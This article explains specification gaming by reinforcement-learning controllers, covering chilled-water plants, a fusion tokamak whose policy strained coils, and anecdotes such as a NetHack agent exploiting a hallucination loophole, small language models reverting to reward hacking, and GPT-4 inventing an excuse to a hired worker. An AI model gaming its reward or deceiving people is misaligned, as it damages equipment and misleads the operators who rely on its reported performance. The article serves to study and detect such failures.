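# Specification gaming by reinforcement-learning controllers in simulated industrial processes

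## How a controller trained in a simulator comes to command a plant

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A training program tries commands, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored higher. Engineers have used it to build controllers for cooling plants, chemical reactors, boilers and power grids, mostly in simulators, since trial and error on real equipment is slow and can break things. But the score only approximates what the plant's owner wants, and the simulator only approximates the plant. A controller can exploit inaccuracies in either to score well with commands that would damage the real equipment. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

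How much harm such a command could do depends on the safeguards between the controller and the machinery. A chilled-water plant, which cools a campus or a large commercial building, has most of the usual ones.

### From a sensor reading to a compressor

The plant has two loops of water that never mix. The chilled-water loop picks up heat from the building's air and carries it to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine driven by a compressor. The chiller moves the heat into the condenser-water loop, which takes it to cooling towers outside, where evaporation removes it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that a learned controller used about 9% less energy than the existing controls at one real plant of this type and 13% less at another. The controller ran each plant for three months, alternating days with the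 existing controls.

Every five minutes, sensors at those sites reported water temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. The policy, the trained function that turns sensor readings into commands, took in 50 of these readings and returned 12 commands, including a temperature for each chiller, a pump flow and the number of cooling towers to run. One command might be 44 °F (about 7 °C) for the water leaving chiller 1. This number is a setpoint, a target value that a lower-level controller tries to hold, so the policy does not drive the compressor itself.

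The setpoint goes to the building management system (BMS), the software that already runs the plant. Normally the BMS follows fixed rules for what to switch on and which setpoints to issue. In the trials it accepted the policy's commands only after an operator flipped a switch. It ran its own safety checks on each command and could change the command before passing it on. If the policy broke a limit by more than the agreed tolerance, or produced no command, control returned to the fixed rules. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a similar arrangement at Google, where the local control system checks commands from a cloud service against its own constraints.

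Below the BMS sits a type of controller that is much older than machine learning. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller keeps comparing the setpoint with the measured value and works out an actuator command $u$ from the difference, the error $e$:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

In a PID controller, the proportional term responds to the current error, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. The integral term responds to accumulated error, which removes a small offset that would otherwise persist. An engineer tunes the three constants $K$. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a PID controller that adjusts the speed of a chiller's compressor. If water leaves at 47 °F and the setpoint is 44 °F, the compressor speeds up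 until the gap closes. The formula does not test whether the setpoint is sensible, so the loop would try to cool the water towards 34 °F in the same way if given that setpoint.

The lowest layer of protection is built into the chiller, which shuts down before the water in it freezes. *RTAC RTHD Low Evaporator Temperature Unit Off*, a support page from the chiller manufacturer Trane, advises setting the leaving-water cutout 5 °F below the lowest setpoint the plant allows. With a lowest setpoint of 40 °F, the chiller would trip at 35 °F. A Trane chiller manual also describes an interlock that keeps the machine from running when no water is flowing, and a limit function that holds the chiller back just short of its low-refrigerant-temperature trip. Because of this limit, the chiller may not reach a very low setpoint.

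These protections are designed to protect the chiller, and a server room that is getting too warm does not trigger them. They also allow a wide range of setpoints. According to Trane's installation manual *CenTraVac Water-cooled Chillers* (2026), one model accepts chilled-water setpoints from 0 to 90 °F, with a default of 44 °F. Luo and colleagues limited their policy to between 40 and 52 °F. The people who configured the software set that narrower range, and a reviewer cannot assume that the chiller would have refused a setpoint outside it. Plants with worse hazards add a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and can bring the plant to a safe state whatever the controller commands.

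Some learned controllers act below the setpoint level. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) classifies controllers by where the learned part attaches. It can tune a PID loop's constants, replace the loop, work alongside a model-based optimiser, or generate setpoints for lower-level controllers. The hotel system in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) directly computes the position of a chilled-water valve, from 0 to 100% open. Because no PID loop smooths that command, the designers added a fixed limiter to the policy's output, which restricts valve movement to ten percentage points per five-minute step.

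### What training optimises

In reinforcement learning applied to a plant, the state is the set of sensor readings at one moment, and the action is the command. The reward is the number the policy is trained to maximise. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy the plant consumed in a five-minute step. An episode is one training run of the simulated plant, from start to a time limit or a failure. The policy begins by issuing more or less arbitrary commands. The training algorithm compares the rewards that followed them, adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring commands more likely, and repeats this over many episodes.

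Since a command has effects later on, the algorithm does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the expected value of a sum over the steps ahead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Ali and colleagues use 0.98 with five-minute steps. At that setting, a reward just under three hours away counts half as much as one now, and a reward a day away counts about 0.3% as much. A command that saves electricity this afternoon but ruins a bearing by spring will therefore raise the discounted total, unless the reward includes an immediate penalty for wear.

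Luo and colleagues looked ahead only 15 minutes, which was too short to enforce their requirement that no chiller switch on or off more than once in two hours. They therefore used handwritten rules, rather than the learned model, to choose how many chillers to run.

Owners specify most of what they want from a plant through constraints rather than the reward. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint, such as a maximum setpoint, is easy to enforce because software can check the command before sending it. An observation constraint, such as a maximum water temperature over the next 15 minutes, is harder to enforce because it depends on a prediction of how the plant will respond, which can be wrong.

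In a simulator there is another way to impose a limit, which is to end the episode when the policy breaches it. Chervonyi and colleagues do this for their hard constraints. Their reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{W/\alpha + 1}$$

where $W$ is the power the plant draws and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant of about 1,000 kW for industrial chillers. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, so an early end forfeits whatever the remaining steps would have earned. Combine the same rule with a reward that is always negative, such as minus the energy used, and the incentive flips: fewer steps mean a smaller total loss, and a policy that breaches a limit quickly may score best. That is a constructed illustration (neither team reports it), but it shows how two reasonable design choices can go wrong together.

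### Why the trials happen in a simulator

A real plant yields data slowly. Luo and colleagues took one reading every five minutes, which gave them around 300 samples a day. In the data-centre experiments of *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026), each episode simulates a full year, so running a thousand episodes on the real building would take a thousand years.

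Exploration is also dangerous, because an algorithm finds out which commands are bad by trying them. Meta (2022) warned of its own data centres that a single miscalculation on a live site could cause a loss of power. If an operator insists on caution, Chervonyi and colleagues point out, the data cover only a narrow band of conditions and the policy learns little about the rest. Their simulator needs about ten seconds to compute five minutes of plant time, which they regard as slow, but it is still about thirty times faster than the plant, and bad commands in it do no physical damage.

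The two main types of simulator are physics-based and fitted. A physics-based simulator calculates temperatures, flows and energy use from equations for heat and fluid flow, given the building's geometry and equipment. Researchers commonly use EnergyPlus, a free building-energy program. A fitted simulator uses few or no such equations and predicts how the plant will behave next from patterns in its logs. Many simulators combine the two approaches. Chervonyi and colleagues, for example, embed thermodynamic formulas for chillers, cooling towers and pumps in a commercial physics package, then set the formulas' constants from measured data.

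Physics-based models tend to be inaccurate outside normal operation. In *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*, Guo and Barooah (2025) tested a chiller model shared by EnergyPlus and another widely used library by cutting the condenser water to a tenth of its normal flow. The model predicted that the water would return at 90 °C. The water should stay below 48.9 °C to avoid damage to pipes and towers, and no real chiller would heat it to near 90 °C, because a condenser can reject only so much heat. The model has no such limit and puts all the building's heat into the water, however hot the water gets. This hardly matters for conventional controllers, since engineers keep their commands within the normal range. But a reinforcement-learning policy learns a plant's limits by getting poor rewards beyond them, so the model must also be accurate outside the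 normal range, where there was little reason to check it.

Models fitted to recorded data can be wrong even during everyday operation. Ali and colleagues first built a simulator that predicted each next step from the seven most similar moments in the hotel's logs. In those logs, valves were open when rooms were hot because the existing controls had opened them to cool the rooms. On some units the simulator reproduced this association without its cause, and on most of them moving the simulated valve had no effect. Valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions on 26 of 45 units. The team added physical corrections to the simulator, but later dropped it and trained on recorded data alone.

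Simulator training can still work. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy, trained in a physics-based simulator, that has directly set the supply airflow in one data-centre region since 2021. Meta reports average savings of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water, with temperatures inside specification. There are few such cases, though. Luo and colleagues had no simulator and trained on the plants' own data. The hotel controller has so far run only in shadow mode on 104 units, where the system logs its commands but does not execute them.

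### Reward flaws and simulator flaws

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For a plant, the intended outcome is everything the owner wants, including requirements so obvious that nobody wrote them down. A policy can score well without achieving that outcome for either of two reasons.

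A reward flaw is a gap between the reward and the intended objective that would exist even in a perfect simulator. In the easiest task that Chervonyi and colleagues set, the reward depends on power use alone and the best policy is to run no chillers. (They meant it as a trivial exercise, and their algorithms solved the version with a single chiller in about 100 training steps.)

A simulator flaw is a place where the simulated plant behaves unlike the real one. A policy trained on the chiller model that Guo and Barooah tested could give the condenser too little water, saving pumping power, and still get credit for full cooling. The saving would be large because pump power falls with roughly the cube of the flow, so a tenth of the flow needs about a thousandth of the power. Guo and Barooah demonstrate the error in the model but report no policy that used it, so this case is anticipated and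 has not been seen in simulation or on equipment.

Reward flaws and simulator flaws have different effects once the policy controls the real plant. A policy that exploits a reward flaw still scores well there, for example by saving electricity while the building overheats. If the policy relied on a simulator flaw, the savings may never appear, but by then the equipment has already received the command. Improving the simulator helps only with simulator flaws, because a flawed reward can be exploited even in an accurate copy of the plant.

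A controller can game its specification without knowing what its owner wants or intending to get round it, although words like "gaming" and "hacking" suggest such intent. Training favours whatever commands scored well, and the owner's unwritten wishes don't affect the score. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the misspecified task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, so a reward that caused no trouble with an earlier training method may still be flawed.

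A strange command does not prove gaming. At one site that Luo and colleagues describe, the supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F, and the policy set a chiller to 47 °F. The chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor on the supply line, so the master sensor measured the water at 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement that the policy found, which is fair if the master sensor was the accurate one.

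## Deciding whether a reported case is specification gaming

The 47 °F setpoint looked like a fault but was probably an improvement. Krakovna and colleagues place loopholes and welcome new solutions on a single spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell them apart. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing reward hacking, similarly notes that a strategy people cannot follow may be a good one that nobody had found, or a bad one that the reward scored wrongly because it lay outside familiar conditions. Someone reading a report of a strange controller can still narrow the possibilities.

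### Questions to ask of a report

One test is whether the reward rose while the intended objective fell. Readers cannot apply it to a report that gives only the training reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the reward. For a chiller plant rewarded for saving energy, these metrics might be room temperatures and compressor starts. If both the reward and the real metrics worsened, the case is a bad policy rather than specification gaming.

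Training involves chance, so a single run may produce an oddity that never recurs. A good report gives the number of training runs, each from a different random seed, that ended in the same behaviour. Repetition across runs rules out a fluke but does not prove gaming.

*Would something else explain it as well?* There are three usual alternatives:

- An under-trained policy sends bad commands because it has not found better ones. A sensible controller would outscore it on the same reward.
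- A policy in an unfamiliar situation, such as its first heatwave, may send commands that made sense only in training. Its reward will usually fall along with the plant's performance, whereas a policy that games a reward flaw goes on scoring well.
- A coding error, such as two swapped sensor readings, can make a policy behave erratically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives unstable or failed learning as the sign of a bug in the observations. But if a bug in the simulator raises the policy's score, and the policy comes to rely on it, that is gaming through a simulator flaw.

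### A clear case and a doubtful one

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairly clear case from a simulated factory. A learned policy steered a virtual worker and was meant to expose flaws in a mobile robot's collision avoidance by getting the robot to hit the worker. The policy received 100 to 200 points for a collision and, to guide learning, up to 1 point for every time step the worker spent near the moving robot. It often learned to make the worker walk up to the robot, trigger its laser scanner and emergency stop, step away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out.

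The policy was collecting points without producing the collisions the team wanted, often enough to stall some simulations completely. The behaviour arose during training, so an unfamiliar situation cannot explain it, and it can be explained without a bug. Huck and colleagues then changed the reward to count only the riskiest moment of each episode. They found no further gaming, and the policy produced more collisions than random behaviour in 24 of 27 test configurations, up from 19.

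Huck and colleagues do not report whether loitering near the robot earned more reward than a collision would have. If it earned less, the policy had not maximized its reward, and under-training would be part of the explanation.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how easy it is to miss that distinction. In a teaching program, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares to reach a goal worth 10 points. Falling into a pit ends the episode and normally subtracts 10 points. When Jueng changed the pit's value to +5, the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs. Jueng at first took this for reward hacking.

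In a world this small, a program can calculate the best policy exactly. With the pit at +5, the best policy still walks to the goal, for a discounted total of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent had met the nearby pit first, and because the pit ended the episode, the agent rarely got far enough to discover the goal. With the pit at +20, the best policy goes to the pit, and the agent again went there in all ten runs. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit value of about 7.8. The agent's behaviour looks the same on both sides of that value, but the remedy changes from better exploration below it to a different reward above it.

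Nobody can calculate the best policy for a plant with 50 sensor readings, but investigators can instead run the plant's existing controls in the same simulator and score them with the same reward. If the existing controls outscore the strange policy, the policy is under-trained, whatever else may be wrong. If the strange policy scores higher while the real metrics get worse, the reward or the simulator favours the behaviour. A report that includes this comparison deserves much more weight than one that only describes what the policy did.

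### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built their definition on the same kind of comparison. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns under the reward as written (the proxy), and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected total under the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

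$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the real outcome worse.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
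| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |

The proxy gives a higher reward for the attic than for the other two rooms together, but the owner prefers those two rooms, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewarded both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner would never rank two policies in opposite orders, even though the kitchen would still earn nothing.

Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof is short if a policy may depend on the whole history of an episode. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A mixed policy can choose between these two at the start of each episode,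 picking the best with a fixed probability. Any other policy $\pi$ scores the same as the mixed policy with some probability $\alpha$ under the first reward, and with some probability $\beta$ under the second. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixed policy with a probability midway between them scores higher than $\pi$ under one reward and lower under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

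Almost any practical plant reward is therefore hackable in this sense, so a reviewer learns little from that label. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, since it counts a reversal between any two policies, including ones that training would never reach. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that hackability does not show whether the policy that training produces is harmful or beneficial.

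Marklund and colleagues also discuss a definition by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan that applies to individual policies. A policy hacks the proxy if it scores higher than a chosen reference policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In a plant, the existing controls are the natural reference, which makes this definition more useful for judging a case. Marklund and colleagues object that it doesn't measure severity. It would give the same label to a policy that wastes a little water and one that wrecks a compressor.

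### The 2022 experiment on more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is, according to Skalse and colleagues, the first peer-reviewed study specifically about reward hacking. Pan and colleagues wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, social-distancing rules in an epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on these rewards and scored the policies on the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the policy's neural network, increasing it by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

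| Environment | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell as networks grew? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
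| Epidemic | Political cost omitted | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, Pan and colleagues saw a sudden change in behaviour at a certain network size, which they call a phase transition. They graph the size of each drop but give no overall figure.

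One such shift came in the traffic task that rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let the controlled cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly, while larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway moved faster, so average speed rose, but the people on the ramp were stuck and the average commute got longer. Observing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this change.

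Factors other than network size also affected the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm when the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, but longer training on a reward with that flaw first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. More testing for infection in the epidemic simulation had a similar but slight effect.

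Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, including some where hacking occurred. A developer therefore cannot rule out hacking by showing that the proxy correlated with the true reward in past data. The researchers also tested three automatic detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. All three were unreliable, each scoring below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

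"Five in nine" should not be read as a failure rate, because Pan and colleagues wrote the flaws on purpose and chose what counted as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took cost as the true objective, but a patient with good insurance might call it a success.

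Later work supports the link with capability but complicates it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers, describes an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that had to find a character called the Oracle. It succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier method had managed. It did this by eating a mould that causes hallucinations, so that a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle and the reward code accepted it. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, and the researchers suspect theirs did because it explored more deeply.

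In a contrasting anecdote, a Minecraft agent used a display glitch to get credit for tools it had not made. A version trained only on the opening minutes of human games, where players reliably make tools, did not do this. The researchers hypothesize that this was because it could already do the task properly.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested a related idea on small language models that had begun solving tasks properly and then went back to hacking. When the experimenters limited how much reward correct solutions could contribute to training, the models returned to hacking sooner. When the tasks were easier, one of two models kept solving them properly throughout. The shift in these models therefore depended partly on how much reward correct solutions could earn. None of these results comes from a plant controller, so the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues saw are a reason for caution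 in industry, but no one has measured how often they happen there.

### Three grades of evidence

The sections that follow give each reported case one of three evidence grades:

- **Seen on equipment:** a policy sent the commands to physical hardware, and someone observed the result.
- **Seen in simulation:** a trained policy showed the behaviour, but only in a simulated plant.
- **Anticipated only:** someone identified a flaw or warned of a behaviour, but reports no policy that showed it.

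Huck and colleagues' virtual worker was seen in simulation. Exploitation of the error in Guo and Barooah's chiller model is anticipated only.

The collection includes an example on physical hardware, though it comes from evolutionary search and not reinforcement learning. In 2002 Bird and Layzell had a program rearrange a physical circuit with the goal of producing a steady 25 kHz signal. The best circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its output was unstable. It had become a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers that stayed steady for the two milliseconds over which the program measured them.

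The grade records only where people saw the behaviour, not whether it was gaming or how severe it was. The 47 °F setpoint, for example, was seen on equipment but was probably not gaming. An anticipated flaw could also do more damage than one already observed.

### Which cases get reported

*AI Finds A Way* collected anecdotes through a call for stories, circulated in professional networks and on social media, and by approaching researchers known to have suitable ones. According to the call, these stories usually spread by word of mouth, so nobody knows how accurate they are. It therefore asked anyone with a second-hand story to name someone who could give a first-hand account. Contributors could also read the paper before final publication. Of the 26 anecdotes, 16 are newly documented and 10 come from public sources such as papers, blog posts and interviews. One of the public ones, the fusion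 controller in the next section, comes from a podcast.

Dharna and colleagues corrected at least one popular story. Press reports in 2023 described the language model GPT-4 as hiring a human on its own initiative to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The evaluators' report shows that researchers suggested hiring someone and supplied the account, although the model itself made up the excuse that it had poor eyesight. The collection also includes a robotics experiment in which a program meant to set fair challenges for two agents seemed to favour one of them, and the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart. First-hand testimony avoids errors introduced by retelling, but it often still depends on the memory of the people who ran the experiment.

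The selection favours memorable cases. The call was for behaviour that surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and a dull failure, such as a policy that slightly overuses a pump, is unlikely to become an anecdote. Anyone judging the field by its best-known stories would expect gaming to be bizarre and easy to spot.

Researchers also tend not to report specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues note that most of the surprises they collected were problems that researchers had to fix before rerunning their experiments. Once the rerun works, researchers can describe only the final reward in the paper. The 16 newly documented cases show how much can go unrecorded. Huck and colleagues also say that publications on their kind of testing had rarely discussed its drawbacks.

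The number of known cases does not show how common gaming is, even when that number is zero for a given type of plant. Evidence of unreported cases may still exist in a project's own files, because a developer who closes a loophole usually has to change the reward, the simulator or the limits on the policy. A reviewer can ask for the history of those changes and the reason for each.

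## A fusion controller that strained the machine

The case with the strongest evidence grade comes from fusion research. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a policy in a simulator and ran it on a real fusion machine. It kept the plasma stable, but in a way the physicists feared would eventually break the hardware. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's controllers in detail but does not mention the strain. A member of the team talked about it in an interview the following year.

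### Nineteen circuits and one network

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles, away from the walls. The Lausanne machine, TCV, is a research tokamak with a vessel 1.5 m high, and it can hold plasmas of many shapes. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, list the 19 coil circuits that the policy commands:

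- Two ohmic circuits act like the primary winding of a transformer. A changing current in them drives a current through the plasma.
- Sixteen poloidal field coils, eight on the inner side of the ring and eight on the outer, shape the plasma and hold it in position.
- One circuit inside the vessel makes fast corrections to the plasma's height.

Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better, but they are unstable. In the tallest one that Degrave and colleagues tested, a small vertical drift would nearly triple in under a millisecond if the controller did nothing.

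Engineers normally divide this work among separate control loops. *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tracey, 2023) lists the usual steps: choose which combination of coils will control each quantity, calculate the currents and voltages in advance, design the feedback controllers, and tune each loop. An engineer who knows that a coil is mechanically unsuited to a job can leave it out at the first step without writing down the reason.

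The learned controller has no such step. A single neural network reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sends a voltage command to every circuit 10,000 times a second. The chilled-water policies had five minutes between commands, but this network has 50 microseconds to compute each command, so no operator could review its commands before they are sent.

### What the training rewarded

The simulator, FGE, models the currents in the coils and vessel and the balance of forces inside the plasma. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of it in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. Between episodes they varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile, none of which they could know exactly in advance. They also added sensor noise and delays.

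The reward combined several objectives. For each, the software measured the gap between the target and the simulated value and converted it to a score between 0 and 1. In *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Felici lists 18 kinds of component. Fifteen describe the plasma, including its current, position, height-to-width ratio and distance from a target outline. The other three, which concern the hardware, are the currents in the poloidal field coils, the difference in current between the two ohmic coils, and a penalty for exceeding voltage limits. None of the 18 measures mechanical force or strain.

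Degrave and colleagues merged the scores in a way that emphasises the worst one. Tracey and colleagues give the formula for one such method:

$$\text{SmoothMax} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for objective $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\alpha$ is a negative constant. Suppose two equally weighted objectives score 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, but with $\alpha = -5$ the combined reward is about 0.33. A policy therefore gains little by sacrificing one listed objective to improve another. An objective missing from the list has no effect on the reward.

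Degrave and colleagues deliberately kept the list short. They write that a good reward function will be "minimally specified", which leaves the learning algorithm free to find its own solution. This sometimes worked well. When they rewarded only the plasma's position and current, the policy made a rounder plasma, which does not have the vertical instability. But the policy was also free to choose which coils to use.

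An episode usually lasted one second of simulated time. Certain conditions ended it early and gave the policy a large negative reward. Felici's examples are coil currents above their limits, a plasma too far from its target, and the simulator failing to find a solution.

The designers also knew that the simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, so they used rewards and ended episodes early to keep the policy out of them. They call this "learned-region avoidance". For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero output when the current in a coil changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage. The designers added a reward component that penalized currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage as it reversed a current. This technique protects only against simulator flaws that the designers already know about.

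### Riedmiller's account

In a 2023 interview that Dharna and colleagues quote at length, Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, described how the controller strained the machine. The Lausanne physicists had spent years refining their own controllers and doubted that a neural network could match them. Riedmiller recalled that they were in awe when a network held a stable plasma for two seconds.

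They then saw that the policy was using coils "that were not meant to keep the plasma stable, but had a different purpose". This achieved the task but put a lot of mechanical strain on the system. According to Riedmiller, a human designer would never have used those coils in a PID controller because of the mechanical risk. The physicists agreed that the policy had found a new control strategy, but asked the team not to use it again because they were afraid that something would eventually break.

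Dharna and colleagues add that the team removed the coils from the policy's action space, the set of commands available to it, and retrained it. The new policy controlled the plasma without the strain.

Two other sources describe unusual coil use by the project's controllers. Degrave and colleagues note that a policy may drive the plasma current with a varying mix of ohmic and poloidal field coils, whereas existing controllers usually keep the roles of the two coil types strictly separate. Freethink's *First AI controls plasma inside fusion reactor* quotes Felici as saying that the controller made the expected plasma but used the magnets "in a completely different way". Neither source mentions strain, so the coil use they describe may have been harmless.

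### Why this was a reward flaw

The policy kept a real plasma stable, so the simulator had predicted the plasma's behaviour well enough. The problem was that the reward did not account for mechanical strain.

The simulator's coils never bend or wear out, but even if they did, the damage would probably have come too late to lower the reward, as with the worn bearing in the first section. The physicists feared damage "at some point", presumably after repeated use, and a training episode lasted about a second. The designers would therefore have had to penalise strain directly or end the episode at a force limit. This may have been feasible, since Felici lists coil-force monitoring among FGE's modules, though he does not say whether the team used it in training.

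Removing the coils was a simpler remedy and the strictest kind of action constraint. It works even if nobody can calculate the strain correctly. However, the policy can no longer use those coils, even for tasks they might do safely, and the remedy deals only with the coils that the physicists had noticed.

This case is specification gaming by the definition used here, because the policy did well on the written objective but failed an unwritten one, that the machine should stay intact. It is less clear whether straining the machine helped the policy. The retrained policy also succeeded, so the coils were not essential. Using them may have raised the reward, or nothing in training may have discouraged their use. Comparing the rewards earned with and without the coils would help to settle this, but Riedmiller does not give that comparison.

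How serious the fault was depends on how much strain the coils could take. The physicists may have turned down a useful discovery if the coils had a wide safety margin, but if the coils were close to their limits, the policy could have wrecked an expensive machine while meeting every target in its reward.

### What the account leaves out

Riedmiller does not name the coils or the experiment. He gives no measured load or design limit, and he does not say whether the physicists measured the strain or inferred it from the coil currents. He also does not say how many training runs produced the same strategy.

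He also reports no damage. The evidence grade "seen on equipment" therefore applies to the policy's use of the coils and, by his account, to the strain, but not to the breakage, which was only anticipated.

The removal of the coils is hard to reconcile with the published experiments. The policies that Degrave and colleagues describe command all 19 circuits, except in an experiment that held two separate plasmas at once. The team disconnected the circuit inside the vessel for that experiment, but their stated reason was that its fast fields seemed unnecessary. The upgraded policies of 2023 again command all 19. Perhaps the team removed the coils only for some experiments, or restored them later with other limits in place.

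The physicists recognised the problem because they knew the machine. Ordinary performance figures would not have revealed it. Degrave and colleagues report typical errors of 0.62 kA in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape in their main demonstration, against goals of 5 kA and 2 cm, but a policy could match those figures while overloading a coil.

A safeguard that monitored only the plasma would not have helped either, because in Riedmiller's account the plasma was stable. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma, and they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for tokamaks that cannot tolerate them.

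### Later tokamak controllers

In 2023, Tracey and colleagues upgraded the TCV controller to make it more accurate, reduce persistent errors and speed up training. They improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cut the training time for new tasks by a factor of three or more. Part of the improvement came from redesigning the reward so that it kept rising until the errors were very small. They also gave the policy the accumulated error as an input, much like the integral term in a PID controller. They then tested the new policies on TCV.

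Tracey and colleagues point out that the reward can include quantities that sensors cannot easily measure, because it is calculated only during training. A designer could therefore include a simulated coil force even if the real coils had no strain gauges. However, operators have no reward signal to watch once the policy is running. In his slides, Tracey also warns against treating simulation results as truth. He says accuracy can rise a great deal in simulation, but the transfer to hardware then needs further work.

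Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) brought the approach to DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak in San Diego. Their policy commands 18 shaping coils, and its reward depends on how closely the plasma matches a target shape and position. In one experiment the policy kept the plasma's centre on target, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Heating was stronger than in the reference case, which raised the plasma's pressure, and the policy produced 15% less total coil current.

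The drift looks more like a policy failing in unfamiliar conditions than like gaming. A plasma that touches the wall can damage it, but the drift also took the plasma away from its target shape, which would have lowered the reward too. For later policies, Subbotin and colleagues changed how the training simulated the plasma's temperature and density. These policies kept the shape within 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm, and they coped better with rapid changes in heating.

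In the newest work, AI agents design the controller. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) presents Praxist, a system in which groups of language-model agents write and test designs over many rounds. An external evaluator scores each design on the task's own metric, and later rounds build on what worked. For tokamak magnetic control, the resulting design beat the baseline on survival (how well it kept the plasma going) but not on precision over the full run.

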